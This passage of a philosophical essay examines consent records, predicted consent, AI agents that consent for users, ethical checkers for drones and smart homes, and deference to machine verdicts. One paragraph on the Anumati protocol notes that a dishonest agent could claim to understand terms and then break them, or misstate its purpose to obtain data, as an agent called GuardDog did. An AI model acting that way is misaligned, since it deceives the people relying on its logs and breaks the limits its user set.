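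Other acts would infringe a right but can be justified without consent. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency when nobody can find out what she wants. Some ethicists say that such a patient has given "presumed consent". Critics call this a fiction because she has agreed to nothing, although it may be reasonable to believe that she would have agreed. The danger to her life can justify the treatment without any appeal to presumed consent. A monitor that detects a dangerous heart rhythm gives the doctor evidence of that danger, but the danger itself justifies the treatment.

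### Consent to an ugly tattoo

The philosopher Kent Hurtig argued in 2020 that valid consent never changes what anyone ought to do overall. In his example, as Laitinen describes it, a tattooist offers a customer a large facial tattoo. It will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, it will distress the customer's friends and family, and the customer will enjoy it only briefly. The customer knows all this and agrees. Hurtig argues that a customer who fails to see that the reasons against the tattoo are much stronger knows too little to consent validly, and one who sees this and agrees anyway is too irrational to do so. On this view, consent is valid only when the reasons already favour the act, and then the act would have been right without it.

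If Hurtig were right, a tattooist with a program that weighed the reasons accurately would not need the customer's answer. Laitinen replies with the example of a beautiful tattoo that would improve the customer's life and that the tattooist offers as a favour. The tattooist may go ahead if the customer agrees but not if the customer refuses, even though refusing means missing out on a benefit. Laitinen also argues that consent can matter without deciding the overall question. In the case of the ugly tattoo, consent removes the objection that the tattooist is violating the customer's body, but the pain, the expense and the family's distress remain.

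The first premise needs only this smaller effect. It makes a waiver or another justification necessary for permissibility, but it does not make a waiver sufficient. So the tattooist may have valid consent and still do something he ought not to do. Some rights may also be impossible to waive. Hurtig and Laitinen both accept that nobody can make slavery permissible by agreeing to become a slave.

Stone raises a related problem by imagining beings who know every relevant fact, know what reason demands and always act on it. If reason's demands were definite, she argues, consent would have no role among these beings, because each would already know what to do. She thinks real people need consent because they are uncertain about what reason and justice require. This seems to imply that consent would matter less as software became better at answering such questions. Under current medical ethics,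 however, doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even if they are certain that the transfusion would save her life.

### Who can waive a right

The second premise is too narrow. A patient who has never been able to make decisions cannot have authorised anyone, yet a proxy may consent to her treatment. The law also gives some officials power over other people's property, as when a sheriff sells a debtor's goods under a court order. The premise should be that the power belongs to the right-holder, someone she has authorised, or someone whom a justified rule entitles to decide for her or to override her right. Even under this wider premise, a program does not gain the power merely because it has access permission or has run a check correctly.

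### Whether a convention could turn a pass into consent

The third premise allows for a patient who tells the hospital to release her record to any study that passes a particular check. She has made the waiver, and the check determines which studies the waiver covers.

A more serious objection draws on Lewinsohn's argument about conventions, that signing on a dotted line commits the signer only because people treat it as a commitment. If a convention can make a signature count as consent, another might make a program's pass count as consent too.

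But the signature convention lets a person express her choice by signing or declining to sign. Under a convention that treated a passed check as her consent whatever she did, she would have no choice to express, so the convention would resemble the sheriff's power more than a signature. Such a rule might be justified, for example if it saved many lives with little burden on patients, but its supporters would have to defend it as a limit on her right.

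Opt-out rules fall somewhere in between, and they depend on whether people have a real chance to object. The patient who sees the nurse coming with a syringe can pull her arm away, so keeping still is some sign that she consents. Mrs Okafor's silence is a much weaker sign if nobody told her that the hospital was checking her record or what it would do once the record passed.

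## Records of consent, predictions of consent and software that agrees for people

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, Mrs Okafor's silence would not count as consent. The regulation defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. A European hospital may, however, have a legal ground other than consent for using Mrs Okafor's data.

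Asking people about every use of their data takes time, and they tire of answering. An organisation can instead rely on a record of a person's earlier answer, predict what the person would say, or accept an answer from software that acts for them.

### The lottery and the ticked box

On 24 September 2013, the German company Planet49 opened an online lottery. The entry form had two checkboxes below the fields for name and address. Ticking the first let sponsors contact the entrant with offers. The second, which Planet49 had already ticked, let the company track her visits to advertisers' websites using cookies, small files stored on her computer. A consumer federation sued, but a Frankfurt appeal court found the cookie box acceptable, reasoning that users would realise they could remove the tick and that the text was clear enough.

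In *Planet49* (2019), a case referred by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. The court reasoned that an "indication" of someone's wishes requires active behaviour, and leaving a tick in place is passive. It added that nobody could establish objectively whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, since she might not have read the text or even noticed the box.

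A database can hide this difference, because the company may store "true" both for an entrant who ticks an empty box and for one who overlooks a pre-ticked box.

Planet49 also argued that people agreed to the cookies by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The Court rejected this because consent must relate to the particular processing, and a company cannot infer it from wishes expressed for another purpose. The copied consent flag in the hospital example has the same defect.

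Even an active tick may not be enough. Entrants could take part only if they ticked the sponsors' box, which linked to a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant did not unsubscribe from enough of them, Planet49 chose up to 30 for her. The Court did not decide whether consent on these terms was freely given, because the German court had not asked. The GDPR requires anyone assessing this to take "utmost account" of whether a service requires consent to data processing it does not need.

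### A consent string for advertisers

The online advertising industry uses a more elaborate record. IAB Europe, a trade association, runs a framework under which a website's pop-up asks visitors how companies may use their data. Software stores each visitor's answers in a TC String, which Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech and upholds sanctions* describes as an alphanumerical code. Companies that bid to show the visitor an advertisement can read the string to see what the visitor allowed.

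A bidder's program can check that the string has the right structure and records a "yes" for the bidder, but not whether the pop-up explained what "yes" meant. In February 2022, the Belgian data protection regulator found the pop-ups' information too generic and vague for users to understand what would happen to their data. It also found that the framework did not give advertising companies an adequate legal ground for what they did afterwards. A string could therefore pass every technical check while recording a choice that fell short of the GDPR's standard.

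Much of the litigation that followed concerned IAB Europe's own role. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the string is personal data, particularly when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising*, the ruling made IAB Europe jointly responsible for recording users' preferences, but not automatically for what other companies did with them. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural reasons but endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the €250,000 fine. The court rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for processing entirely within the bidding system. These rulings mean that a record of consent can need its own legal ground, because it is data about the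 person who made the choice.

### Consent apps and perfect records

Several companies have launched apps that let two people record their agreement before they have sex. In *Could There Ever Be an App for That?* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that these apps produce distorted records, stripped of context, which may make the problems around sexual assault worse. He doubts that any app could do much better.

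A woman might tap "yes" at 11:00 and change her mind at 11:30. She might have agreed to one act and not another, or tapped because the man was standing over her. The app would store the same "yes" in each case, and he could later show it to the police. An app that asked her again every few minutes would keep a more current record, but few people would use it, and it would collect far more intimate data.

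A signed form is better evidence of consent in surgery than in sex, partly because a patient under anaesthetic can't change her mind before the incision. In sex, consent matters from moment to moment, and a stored "yes" doesn't show that someone has since gone quiet or pulled away, which a partner can notice.

Better records of consent do not ensure that people understand what they accept. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes a system he built for a consumer technology company. It stored every version of the terms of service unaltered and linked each user's acceptances in a chain, so that the company could show which version a user had accepted and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. In his view, the chain was precise proof of acceptance but no evidence that users had understood the terms.

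### Predicting what a patient would choose

A record of consent is no use if the person never answered the question. When a patient arrives unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that tested such predictions. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their relatives or other surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

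Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want and look for patterns by characteristics such as age and sex. A program would then use these patterns to estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely want. Smucker and colleagues had found in 2000 that guessing the most common preference predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing.

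These results offer only limited reassurance. They suggest that an algorithm could be as accurate as relatives, but relatives are often wrong. The results also concern imagined illnesses, and a healthy person's answer about life on a ventilator may differ from what she would say after a month on one.

Some critics object to the kind of evidence a predictor uses. If surgeons amputated an unconscious patient's leg because 80 per cent of women her age would have agreed, she might complain that her own reasons played no part. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares the problem to courts' reluctance to decide cases on statistics alone. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor*, argue that such criticisms give no reason to reject the predictor. A relative's guess is not the patient's own reasoning either, and it may depend heavily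 on what the relative would want. The personal version would partly meet the objection because it would draw on the patient's own words, though she may have written them without medical treatment in mind.

Patients may also care who decides. A woman might want her daughter to choose for her, knowing that the daughter will sometimes guess wrong. A hospital that followed the more accurate program would give her the treatment she preferred but override her wish about who decides. Hospitals could reduce this problem by asking patients in advance how they want the decision made, or by giving the daughter the prediction as evidence and letting her decide.

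### Would have agreed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a well-known reason for distinguishing a prediction of consent from consent. In *The Original Position* (1973), he responded to John Rawls's argument that just principles are those people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man does not know on Monday that his painting is valuable and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns its value. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday.

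In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments. What someone would have agreed to cannot replace her last word, but it can indicate whether a decision fits her commitments.

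This explains why a prediction has more weight for an unconscious patient. She cannot decide now, so if she left no instructions and appointed nobody to decide for her, the main way doctors can respect her autonomy is to choose treatment that fits her values. Mrs Okafor, by contrast, can be reached by telephone. Suppose the hospital had a program that predicted her answers perfectly, and it predicted that she would let a new study use her name. If the hospital sent the record without calling her, the result would fit her commitments, but the hospital would have made a decision that was hers to make. She could reasonably object even if she admitted that she would have said yes.

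A prediction can still help the hospital decide whether to ask. If the program predicts with fairly high confidence that Mrs Okafor would refuse, the hospital can spare her the call. If the prediction is wrong, she may miss a chance to take part in research she would have liked, but her right over her record has not been violated.

### Predicting permissions for AI agents

Software developers have a practical reason to predict consent. An AI agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may need a dozen pieces of personal data to book a flight. If it asks the user about each one, it saves her little effort over booking the flight herself.

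Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a program could decide for a person what data to share. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each item of data, the choices were to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

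The predictor combined a language model with a second program, which looked for users with similar histories and inferred the user's answer from theirs. The language model received this program's recommendations, a description of the user, including her attitude to privacy, and examples of her earlier decisions. The researchers tested the predictor on questions they had held back from it. They counted only "always" and "never" answers and excluded participants who had given too few of them, leaving 7,563 decisions from 181 people.

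The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a program that always answered "share". Without any of a user's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than that program. It wrongly predicted permission for 15.2 per cent of the refusals, or about 350 of 2,319. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent on the quarter of requests where it was most confident, but the user would have had to answer the rest herself.

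Accuracy varied widely between users. For the least predictable fifth, it was about 70 per cent. One user readily shared data about travel, health and home but tended to refuse requests about finance, shopping and social life, and the predictor was right about this user only 49 per cent of the time. People who draw careful distinctions are harder to predict, and they may also be the ones who most want to decide for themselves.

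Accuracy here means agreement with what participants clicked, which often differed from what they should have shared. The researchers had added requests for data the task did not need to some questions. When participants wrongly believed the task needed this data, they agreed to share it nearly four times out of five. A predictor that learned from these answers could reproduce them accurately and still share data without the user's informed consent.

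Wu and colleagues propose that the user should keep control, with ways to make uncertain decisions herself and to revoke permissions. Some of their participants' answers are also instructions, not just data for predictions. A user who chooses "always share my calendar with the travel tool" has said what the program should do in future cases. If the program infers from this that she would also share her passport number, that is a guess. She could choose to be bound by such guesses, as she could let a friend decide for her, but she doesn't make that choice by clicking "always" for the calendar.

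### Agents that agree for their users

Daniel Le Métayer and Shara Monteleone's *Automated Consent Through Privacy Agents* (2009) examined the idea of delegating consent to a privacy agent, software that would manage a person's data for her. She would define her privacy rules once, with whatever information and help she needed, and the agent would apply them faithfully to each request. They hoped this would produce better consent than a series of hurried clicks, because she would think through her choices in advance and undisturbed.

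The GDPR leaves some room for this, since its preamble lists "choosing technical settings" among the ways to consent. But she has to choose the settings herself. If the agent comes set to share everything and she never opens the settings page, she is much like the lottery entrant who left the box ticked. Consent must also be specific, which is hard to achieve with a rule such as "accept all advertising cookies" that covers websites she has never heard of.

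The European Commission proposed a legal basis for automatic signals of this kind in its draft Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed amendments in the text of the GDPR. Websites would have to let people give or refuse consent through automated, machine-readable signals, and the makers of major web browsers would have to provide a way to send them. Media services would not have to accept the signals. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it, and both can amend it.

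Browser signals about tracking are better suited to refusing than to agreeing. A person can refuse all tracking without knowing who will ask or why, because a refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed. The GDPR requires consent to be both, and a general "yes" set in a browser may include too little about each website to qualify.

Kadaboina's *Anumati* takes delegation further, with a protocol for agents that accept services' terms on their users' behalf. The service publishes its terms as numbered clauses, and the user's agent must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. Before each later action, the agent records which clause it consulted, what it decided and why. Kadaboina calls this "proof of adherence", whereas his old system produced only proof of acceptance.

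In a demonstration, an agent seeking marketing insights accepted a data service's terms, which prohibited combining people's data to build profiles of their behaviour. The agent's own check against the terms blocked its request for an analysis for that purpose, but its request for a statistical analysis went through.

The protocol would be useful in a dispute, but "proof" is too strong a name for it. Kadaboina concedes that the agent reports whether it understood a clause, and that a dishonest agent could report understanding and then break the rule. The service also relies on the agent to state its purpose. An agent could ask for a statistical analysis and build profiles from the results, much as GuardDog obtained patients' records by claiming that it needed them for treatment. Even an accurate and complete log establishes only what the agent agreed to, not whether the user had authorised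 it to agree. That depends on what she had told the agent beforehand.

### When a standing instruction carries consent

A standing instruction is a general permission that someone gives in advance. It can plausibly count as her consent to a later action, even if she does not know about the action when it happens. Pistilli and Trevelin identify specificity, foreseeability and reversibility as the assumptions behind traditional consent, and these suggest three conditions. She must know which data, recipients and purposes the instruction covers, the later use must be of a kind she could have foreseen, and she must be able to withdraw the instruction before the next use. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. As with any consent, she must also be competent and act voluntarily when she gives the instruction.

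If these conditions hold, the software that applies the instruction only has to recognise the cases that she has already decided.

Suppose Priya tells her shopping agent to share her purchase history with her supermarket for "personal offers". In March the supermarket sends her a coupon for the coffee she buys every week, which her instruction clearly covers. In June it starts predicting which customers are pregnant, and sends her a coupon for nappies before she has told anyone she is pregnant. Pistilli and Trevelin recount that the American retailer Target made such predictions from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. Priya's agent allows the sharing both times because the data, the recipient and the stated purpose have not changed.

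Priya's instruction to send personal offers probably does not cover the prediction, although the supermarket might argue that she received what she asked for. People can consent to uses that nobody has listed, as blood donors do when they authorise any future trial. But those donors know that others will choose the trial, and they have that kind of use in mind. The words "personal offers" gave Priya no hint that the supermarket would work out facts about her body that she had told nobody. The case would have been closer if the settings page had mentioned offers based on health or family life.

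Priya can withdraw the instruction in June, and the agent will stop sending her purchases, but the supermarket already knows about the pregnancy. A better agent would have stopped and asked her when the use changed. Under Kadaboina's protocol, a new version of the supermarket's terms would require fresh consent, but the agent would give it, so Priya would hear about the change only if the agent judged that it mattered to her. If the supermarket saw pregnancy predictions as another way to choose personal offers, it might not change its terms, and Priya would first learn of the predictions from the coupon.

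## Whether a machine's verdict can make an action morally right

Priya's agent checked each transfer of her data against her instruction. It had no rule about whether a shop should infer that a customer is pregnant. Researchers have tried to write such rules, and have built programs that test the ethics of an action before a machine carries it out. Two of these projects concern uncrewed aircraft.

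### An ethical governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set limits. The program allows or blocks each lethal action that the robot's control system proposes. When it blocks an action, it reports the rule that the action would break, so the robot or its commander can plan again.

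The governor's rules are prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the orders for a mission, and obligations come from the orders alone. Each rule is a logical formula about the robot's situation. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, applies if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor evaluates a proposed attack in this order:

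1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition may apply.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none does, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. The governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and compares that harm with a table. At the lowest of five levels of military necessity, the table allows no collateral damage. At the highest, it allows a high level.

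People write the rules and authorise the mission, and the procedure runs only while someone has assumed responsibility for it. The responsibility advisor, a companion program described in Communications of the ACM, includes an override for the operator.

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

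These runs show that the program applied its rules as its designers intended, at least in the scenarios they tried, but not that the taxi passengers' deaths would have been justified. The same table would have forbidden the strike if someone had given the mission the lowest level of military necessity. The team described the table's values as purely hypothetical and made a "major assumption" that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

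### An aircraft that picks the least serious violation

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved a property of their program's choices. They gave an unmanned civilian aircraft a ranked list of ethical concerns, with harm to people at the top. If the aircraft's normal plans fail, a planner offers others and labels each with the concerns it might violate. The program compares the most serious violations first. For example, when the aircraft runs low on fuel, it can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. It chooses the road. The power lines and the road both count as critical infrastructure, but in the field with power lines the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground.

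The proof used model checking, a method in which a program explores every state that another program can reach. In the scenario that Dennis and colleagues checked, a second aircraft flies straight at the first and may appear or disappear at any moment. The first aircraft can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. Whenever it chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took less than half a minute and covered 54 states.

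Dennis and colleagues call this work preliminary and acknowledge that people outside the program supply the ranking. The program also does not account for how badly a plan violates a concern. It treats two plans alike if both carry the label "do not collide with people", even when one endangers two people and the other two hundred.

A proof of this kind would also hold for a terrible ranking. In another of the paper's scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The text has the aircraft turn away, but the printed code lists the ranks in the opposite order, presumably by mistake. A program that applied the paper's rule to the printed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could confirm that it had followed its ranking.

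### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake their team made. They had programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. Their model gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

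The designers expected that if a fire broke out at night, the house would turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave, but the program ruled this out. People needed the light to find their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one. The condition forbids this even when the good effect is ten times larger, as it was here.

Dennis and Fisher argue that many people reviewing these rules would have missed the problem, so approval from the people who will live with the rules is not enough. They recommend also testing a program in scenarios where the right action is already known. The testers then need a moral judgement that does not come from the program. The designers knew they had a mistake to fix because everyone could see that evacuating the house was right.

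### When a signal changes what is right

In these projects, the program's verdict does not make the action right. Bombing the funeral would have been wrong even if Arkin's team had never built a governor or someone had switched it off.

A change in a traffic light, by contrast, does affect what a driver may do, because when the light turns green, drivers on the other road have a red light and expect traffic from this side. The law and drivers' habits give the signal this effect. A driver who sees a child in the road must still brake, even on green.

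A machine's output can help to make an action right when people need a common signal and have a legitimate way of choosing one. A shared signal might stop two commanders from getting in each other's way, but it would not make it right to destroy a convoy when doing so would also kill people in a taxi.

### Following a checker that is usually right

It may be sensible to follow a verdict even if it does not make an action right. The best argument for this comes from Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which he called the service conception. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. The central one is that people conform better to the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't. The authority must also base its directives on an attempt to weigh those reasons, and conforming to reason must be more important in the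 matter at hand than deciding for oneself. If all three conditions hold, a directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons.

Suppose a hospital clerk must decide whether to release records in response to 2,000 urgent requests, each with a right answer. A checker gets 1 per cent wrong and the clerk gets 5 per cent wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expected results are as follows.

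| | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 1,881 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Clerk wrong | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |

The clerk makes 100 mistakes if he relies on his own judgement and 20 if he always follows the checker. The two disagree about 118 requests, and the checker is right about 99 of them, or 84 per cent. He therefore needs a good reason to overrule it, and feeling confident is not enough if he feels just as confident when he is wrong.

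He might have a good reason not to follow the checker. Suppose he learns that its 20 mistakes are the 20 requests about patients who have changed their surname. If he uses his own judgement for those and follows the checker for the rest, he can expect only one mistake. *Against Deference to Authority* makes a similar objection to Raz, arguing that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when they have reason to, is likely to lead to better outcomes than deference that excludes their own reasons.

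The calculation also depends on somebody knowing the right answers, because testers can measure an error rate of 1 per cent only by comparing the verdicts with answers they trust. They can check whether a form has a signature by looking at it, but when the program judges how many bystander deaths are morally acceptable in an attack, they can only compare its verdict with other people's moral opinions.

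It is also doubtful whether a checker could be an authority in Raz's sense. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) explains, a directive must represent, or be taken to represent, some agent's view of how people ought to behave. The governor's output might qualify, because its designers and the mission's commanders had such a view, but a classifier's score may not represent anyone's view. Even if the checker isn't an authority, the clerk can treat its verdict as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and the figures still give him a reason to follow it.

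### Decisions that belong to someone else

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that getting better results by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason to establish that person's authority. A man might bake better bread by doing whatever his neighbour tells him, but that doesn't give her a right to his obedience. If he ignores her and the loaf fails to rise, he has been foolish, but he hasn't wronged her.

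Raz's own theory also limits deference. In Kirby's account, Raz holds that people partly create their own lives through their choices, so it is sometimes better for a person to decide for herself even if someone else would decide more accurately. Suppose a program judges whether joining a study fits Mrs Okafor's interests and values, and is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, while she is wrong in 5 per cent. She may want to consult it, but she has good reason to make the decision herself, because choosing what to share about her own body, and with whom, is one of the ways she shapes her life. When the question is whether the ward's drinking water is safe, it matters more that the hospital is right than that each patient decides for herself.

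However accurate the program is, it does not give the hospital her power to consent. For the same reason, the clerk's table is relevant only to requests he has the authority to decide.

### Taking moral answers on trust

The clerk may release the right records without understanding why that was right. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people who take moral views on trust lack moral understanding, which she thinks they need to act well for the right reasons. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat, starts to wonder whether it is wrong and believes a reliable friend who tells her that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why or apply the reason to a new case, such as wearing leather.

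In 2014, David Enoch defended moral deference by appealing to the risk to other people. Someone who knows that a friend is a better judge of a moral question, but acts on her own view anyway, is more likely to wrong others. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may lack something valuable, but he thinks it is wrong to put others at greater risk to gain it.

Enoch's argument seems stronger in the clerk's case, because the right outcome matters more to the patients than the clerk's moral development does. Hills's point becomes important when a patient complains, because a clerk who can only report that the check passed gives her no reason that she could accept or dispute. The clerk could follow the checker today and still learn the reasons behind its verdicts.

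Deference also requires reason to think the adviser is reliable, but studies of AI moral advice have mostly measured what people think of the advice. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations by people with evaluations by the language model GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including how trustworthy they seemed. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, slightly above advice from *The Ethicist*, a column in the New York Times. Participants in the second study also rated how correct the advice was, but these ratings were still opinions. Neither study had an independent set of right answers, so neither gives an error rate like the one in the clerk's example.

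Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer, because two contradictory answers can't both be correct. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. People who read its advice tended to move towards whichever answer they saw, even if they knew it came from a chatbot. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

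### Ethics that doesn't fit into rules

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could capture everything a virtuous person knows. Whatever the rules were, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy's explanation is that a fact that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If someone lends you a book, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you discover that he stole it from a library.

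The smart home seems to fit this description. The use of electricity is a reason against leaving the lights on in an empty room, but hardly an objection when a family needs them to escape from a fire. A defender of rules could reply that the designers only needed a better model. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to treat the use of electricity as a later consequence of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation instead of a means to it. That would allow the evacuation, but the team that built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues describe the task of putting ethics into a form machines can use as a challenge for philosophical research.

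Developers don't need to write every rule for a program that learns from examples, so McDowell's objection has less force against it. But they lose the explicit conditions that made the proof about the unmanned aircraft possible. Dennis and Fisher say that formal verification of such systems may currently be out of reach, though developers can still test them. Even if ethics as a whole doesn't fit into rules, parts of it may. For example, a hospital can write a useful rule against giving a patient a drug she is allergic to without having a complete moral theory.

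In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, a woman who missed her own father's death might tell a friend to go and see their father. A program that gave the same advice would lack the experience that makes hers worth hearing.

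Sparrow's argument is persuasive for advice of this kind but seems weaker for software checks. A warning that a drug could kill a patient is urgent because of her allergy, and it is equally urgent whether it comes from a nurse or a program. Sparrow also concedes that philosophers still disagree about what ethics is, so someone with a different view of ethics could reject his conclusion about machines.

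### When reliance is an excuse

People who act on a wrong verdict may still have an excuse, depending on what they knew about the check and what they could reasonably have found out.

Suppose a nurse gives a child a dose of painkiller that a software dose checker has approved, but the dose is too high because the manufacturer's table contained a wrong figure. The nurse took due care. She had good grounds to trust the checker for this kind of patient, because the hospital had tested it on children's doses and told her so. The dose looked ordinary, and nothing else suggested a mistake.

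If the screen had said "adults only", she would have been negligent, because even an excellent checker for adults gives little evidence about a child. She would also have been negligent if the dose had been ten times what she usually gives and she hadn't called the pharmacist. The pass was some evidence that the dose was safe, but her own experience would have been strong evidence that it wasn't, and the call would have taken two minutes.

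Raz put a similar requirement on authority. In a passage from *The Problem of Authority* that Kirby quotes, he wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, but the requirement is plausible for excuses. If a nurse trusts a checker without any idea of how well it works, she is lucky if it is accurate, and she can't cite its accuracy afterwards as evidence that she was careful.

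People should take more care when an error would do more harm. An error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable in a program that sorts appointment letters, since a telephone call would fix most mistakes. An officer who let the ethical governor fire with the same error rate could expect about one in every hundred attacks to be wrongful. The officer would also need evidence that the robot could identify its targets, because the governor's designers only assumed that it could.

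Ignoring a check can be negligent too. If the clerk knows the figures and overrules the checker whenever he disagrees with it, he can expect to make 80 more mistakes than if he had followed it, and the fact that he thought for himself doesn't excuse them.

Even if the nurse is not to blame, she has given the child too much of the drug, so she should get help at once and tell the parents what happened. Her excuse does not settle whether the hospital must pay compensation, which is a legal question.

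## When law treats a machine's output as a decision or a contract

Before a court can decide who must pay for a wrong output, it may have to decide whether the output had any legal effect. A letter from a tax office's computer might cancel a debt or change nothing, depending on whether a legal rule treats the letter as a decision.

### How one thing counts as another

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand counts as a bid in an auction room if the hammer hasn't come down yet, but not on a bus.

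Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this idea into a formal logic in 1996, in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. They write

A ⇒ₛ B

for "within institution s, A counts as B". If A happens, B is then a fact for the purposes of that institution. The most useful cases are about actions. If E(x, A) means that x brings about A, then

E(x, A) ⇒ₛ E(y, F)

means that when x brings about A, this counts in s as y bringing about F. For a bidder, x and y are the same person. When an agent signs a lease for a landlord, x is the agent and y is the landlord.

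*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, separates this kind of effect from causation, as Raz does. Anyone can make a printer produce a letter by pressing a key, but whether the letter counts as a decision depends on the institution's rules and the role of the person who pressed the key.

An official's power to decide is separate from both permission to use it and the physical ability to act. In 2014, Ian Celantano, an officer of the Australian Taxation Office in Hobart, had the legal power to cancel any amount of interest on a late tax bill. He believed that an internal policy limited officers at his level to A$75,000. If he had deliberately cancelled A$300,000, he would have gone beyond his employer's permission, but the taxpayer could still have been freed from the interest. If the office's computers and telephones had failed, he would have kept his power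 but been unable to use it that day. A dog catcher, by contrast, can physically type and post a tax demand, but he has no power to tax anyone, so whoever receives the demand can ignore it.

### A letter that nobody read

The dog catcher comes from a dissent in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case about a letter that Celantano sent. Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Office to cancel all the interest.

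Celantano discussed the request with Pintarich by telephone. According to Celantano's note, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the Office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich also remembered asking for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

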